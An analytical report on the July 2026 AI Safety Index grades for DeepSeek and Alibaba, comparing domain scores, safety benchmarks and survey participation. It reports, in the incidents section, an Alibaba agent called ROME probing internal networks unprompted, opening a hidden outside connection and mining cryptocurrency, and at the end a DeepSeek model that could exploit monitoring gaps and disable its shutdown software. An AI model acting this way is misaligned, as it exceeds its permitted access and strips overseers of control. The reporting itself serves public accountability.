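DeepSeek fell from a D to an F in the AI Safety Index of 7 July 2026, while Alibaba Cloud kept its D-minus. DeepSeek's score dropped from 1.02 to 0.47, the largest fall of any company, and it placed eighth of nine. Alibaba placed sixth with 0.87, down from the 0.98 that had put it last in December. It moved up only because DeepSeek and xAI fell below it. The French developer Mistral entered in last place with 0.33. No later edition is known.

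### The grades side by side

FLI published letters but no numbers for the six domains this time. The December numbers are in brackets.

| Domain | DeepSeek, December 2025 | DeepSeek, July 2026 | Alibaba, December 2025 | Alibaba, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D (1.00) | F | D (1.00) | F |
| Current harms | D+ (1.67) | D- | D+ (1.43) | C- |
| Safety frameworks | F (0.55) | F | F (0.55) | D- |
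| Existential safety | F (0) | F | F (0) | F |
| Governance | D (1.14) | F | D+ (1.34) | D- |
| Information sharing | C- (1.74) | D- | D+ (1.54) | D |
| Overall | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |

If FLI rounded down as in earlier editions, a D-minus means a score between 0.70 and 0.99. In that case, DeepSeek lost at least 0.75 points in information sharing and at least 0.68 in current harms, out of about 3.28 across all six domains. It would still have failed if it had kept only its December score for current harms, but would have just reached a D-minus if it had kept its December scores in both domains.

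DeepSeek's four Fs must add up to more than 0.8 points, whereas its Fs in July 2025 were all zeros. Some reviewers therefore gave the company better than an F in at least one of those four domains.

Alibaba's scores rose in current harms and safety frameworks but fell by more in risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Alibaba had been 0.04 behind DeepSeek in December and was 0.40 ahead in July. Current harms accounts for 30 to 54 per cent of that lead.

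In December, FLI had hoped that recent progress at some of the five weaker companies would help close their gap to the top three. Only Meta's score rose, and the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 1.28 to 1.48 grade points.

### How DeepSeek stayed in the index

FLI nearly left DeepSeek out of this edition. It chose companies partly from the Arena leaderboard (formerly LMArena) of 11 April 2026, when DeepSeek had no model in the top ten. FLI kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of the company's "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research". DeepSeek released its V4 model after 11 April, and FLI graded the company on V4. DeepSeek may not be included in the next edition.

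FLI graded Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max but took the benchmark results from a preview of its successor, Qwen3.6-Max. The graded and benchmarked models matched more closely than in December, when one of Alibaba's best results came from a smaller open-weight model.

FLI also added two indicators to the current harms domain, bringing the index's total to 37. One covers serious safety incidents and how the company responded, and the other covers military use of AI. If a reviewer weighted all nine indicators in the domain equally, the new ones would make up about 3.7 per cent of the overall score. Two of December's eight reviewers left the panel, and Robert Trager of the University of Oxford joined.

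### The same blanks, but lower grades

By 3 June 2026, when FLI stopped collecting evidence, neither company had published any dangerous-capability tests of its graded model. FLI entered "Not Mentioned" for both DeepSeek's V4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max in all five areas it checked: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming, and manipulation. It found no outside testing before release and no bug bounty at either company.

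The evidence was just as thin in December, when both got a D for it. The grading scale had hardly changed, and an F still meant no credible assessment. The reviewers seem to have applied the scale more strictly, and the new grade fits its wording better than the old one. The stricter marking lowered each company's overall score by at least 0.05, but it can't explain why their grades diverged.

Neither company had published a safety framework, although FLI had recommended one to both in December. Alibaba still rose to a D-minus in that domain. According to FLI, companies without a framework got some credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic and used only as a reference". Alibaba and Z.ai got slightly more because they had dedicated safety teams. FLI said Alibaba had one team working on the Qwen models and another on security for the whole company.

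Having a safety team is weak evidence of how a company manages severe risks. Outsiders cannot learn from it at what point Alibaba would hold back a model, or who would decide. Meta did much more to earn its C-minus. It published a fuller framework and a safety report on its new model, Muse Spark, with test results for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for loss of control.

### DeepSeek's benchmark results were mixed

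Alibaba's C-minus for current harms was partly due to its benchmark results, which one reviewer called "stronger than expected". FLI wrote that DeepSeek and Mistral did much worse than the other companies. That is fair to Mistral, which came last on all four sets of benchmarks, but too harsh on DeepSeek.

| Benchmark | Better score | DeepSeek R1, December 2025 | DeepSeek V4, July 2026 | Alibaba, December 2025 | Alibaba, July 2026 |
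|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | Higher | 0.87 | 0.80 | no result | 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench | Higher | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| TrustLLM | Higher | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Center for AI Safety tests | Lower | 62.9 | 60.2 | 71.3 | 56.3 (five of six tests) |

DeepSeek's V4 refused far more of the harmful requests in AIR-Bench than R1 had. It scored 0.78 on AIR-Bench and 0.57 on TrustLLM, about the same as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on both. But Google got a C for current harms and DeepSeek got a D-minus.

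The results behind DeepSeek's lower HELM Safety average are also mixed. The company's score on HarmBench, the jailbreak test, rose from 0.47 with R1 to 0.68 with V4. The average fell because V4 scored only 0.49 on BBQ, the test of social discrimination, where R1 had scored at least 0.95.

BBQ counts only answers that match the expected text exactly, so a model can lose marks for the format of its answers. Google's model scored 0.00, which suggests a formatting problem. Its published average of 0.87 covers only the other four tests, while DeepSeek's average includes BBQ. Without BBQ, DeepSeek's V4 would have averaged slightly more than Google's model.

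Alibaba's improvement on the Center for AI Safety tests is partly due to missing data. Its Qwen model had no result for attacks on AI agents, a test on which DeepSeek scored 90.9 out of 100 (lower is better). On the five tests that both models took, DeepSeek did slightly better, averaging 54.1 to Qwen's 56.3.

Alibaba still had the stronger results overall. Its 0.98 on HELM Safety was the highest of the eight companies with results, and it scored 0.99 on HarmBench. DeepSeek handled plainly harmful requests better than before but had not improved against determined attacks. Its score for attacks on agents was almost unchanged from R1's 90.1, and FAR.AI's testers got past V4 Pro's safeguards nearly every time.

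### Two incidents and a doubtful entry

DeepSeek's benchmark results had not clearly worsened, so the new indicator on safety incidents probably helped lower its grade for current harms. Under that indicator, FLI listed a DeepSeek database that researchers at the security firm Wiz had found open to anyone on the internet in early 2025. It held more than a million records, including users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed it within about half an hour of Wiz's warning but never replied. The leak predated both of DeepSeek's previous grades, but the index had no indicator for such incidents until 2026.

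Alibaba's incident was arguably more alarming. During a routine training run, an experimental agent called ROME probed internal networks without being instructed to. It also opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall, rather than the research team, caught this. The researchers then described the incident in a paper on their system for training agents.

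The reviewers said Alibaba had "properly addressed" the problem, and FLI praised the company for disclosing its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than its peers. The ROME paper is the clearest example of Alibaba publishing safety-relevant evidence after November 2025, but it describes one failure and does not evaluate the safety of Qwen 3.5 Max.

The other new indicator, military use, probably mattered less. FLI noted US allegations that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had supported the Chinese military. Alibaba and Z.ai publicly deny the allegations. According to FLI, the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.

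Alibaba may also have benefited from a mistake in the grading sheet. Its entry on incidents lists emergency controls, including the ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours, a full emergency drill and a round-the-clock duty team. FLI cites the company survey as the source, but Alibaba did not answer it. Z.ai did, and had described the same 12-hour control in December, so FLI most likely put Z.ai's answers in Alibaba's row.

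The reviewers saw this sheet, but it is unknown whether the entry influenced anyone's grade. Even if it raised Alibaba's score for current harms by a full letter, Alibaba's overall score without it would have been about 0.70, which is on the boundary between a D-minus and an F but still ahead of xAI and DeepSeek.

### What the survey was worth

Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, which Axios reported did not answer the survey, took the last four places. The five companies that answered took the first five, as in December. The scores near the line between the two groups do not support the conclusion that answering helps a company's ranking, even though the order alone looks like strong evidence for it.

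Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba did not answer it and scored 0.87. They got the same letter grade in five of the six domains, including information sharing, where FLI counts participation in the survey. Alibaba did better in the sixth, governance. Alibaba's entry seems to contain some of Z.ai's answers, which makes the comparison less clear.

A company's answers to FLI can also include evidence that doesn't help its grade. In December, Z.ai described outside testing before release and scored 1.50 for risk assessment. This time it told FLI that it had commissioned no such testing for its new model, GLM-5, and got an F.

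Between the editions, Meta began answering the survey and rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Neither case isolates the survey's effect, because Meta had also published its safety report on Muse Spark in the meantime, and reviewers criticised xAI for gaps in its risk assessment and for Grok's mass production of sexualised images, including some of children.

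DeepSeek and Alibaba are a better comparison because neither answered the survey in December or July. The 0.40 difference between them must therefore come from public evidence, most visibly Alibaba's benchmark results and its account of the ROME incident. But outside researchers ran the benchmarks, so Alibaba got much of its advantage without publishing the documents that FLI had asked for.

DeepSeek's drop in information sharing is harder to explain. FLI's summary of that domain does not discuss the company. In December, FLI noted that DeepSeek's employees were speaking more openly about frontier risks, but in July it listed no progress by DeepSeek.

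### Less credit for Chinese rules and for silence

FLI wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than "independent safety leadership". It also told each company to do more than follow the government's lead, which it called "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. FLI made the same comments about Alibaba and DeepSeek, so regulation does not explain the difference between their ratings.

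FLI still found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed frontier AI risks. It added the country's 2026 measures on human-like AI services to its list of binding rules, and noted that the government was acting against companies that failed to label AI-generated content. A recommended national standard for testing model alignment was under review.

DeepSeek's thin public record had previously seemed to protect its governance grade, but this time the company got an F, as did Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at the three companies, while others noted that there were no reported cases of retaliation. Alibaba got a D-minus, although reviewers again raised its treatment of the employee who had reported a sexual assault.

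### Press coverage and newer evidence

DeepSeek's F drew more attention than Alibaba's D-minus, at least in South Korea. The newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported the failing grades of DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral in *“AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴”* (2026) but did not mention Alibaba or Z.ai. The headline means roughly "AI companies, absorbed in development, retreat on safety".

The AFP story that NDTV carried grouped Alibaba with DeepSeek and Z.ai as Chinese makers of open models in the bottom half of the ranking. Alibaba releases many Qwen models openly, but it kept the weights of the graded model private. The story included no reply from DeepSeek or Alibaba. eWeek cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. This caution is especially relevant to V4, which has mixed benchmark results and missing documents.

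Two reports from October 2026 came too late to affect the grades. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released since 2021 by nine Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were available by launch.

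That supports FLI's finding that Chinese developers publish little, though the companies may have run private tests. The count weights every release equally, so it doesn't show how often the companies tested their most capable models. The summary also gives no separate figures for Alibaba or DeepSeek.

The other report covers only DeepSeek. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese AI safety group found that the company's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions. The model could still exploit gaps in monitoring and disable software meant to shut it down.
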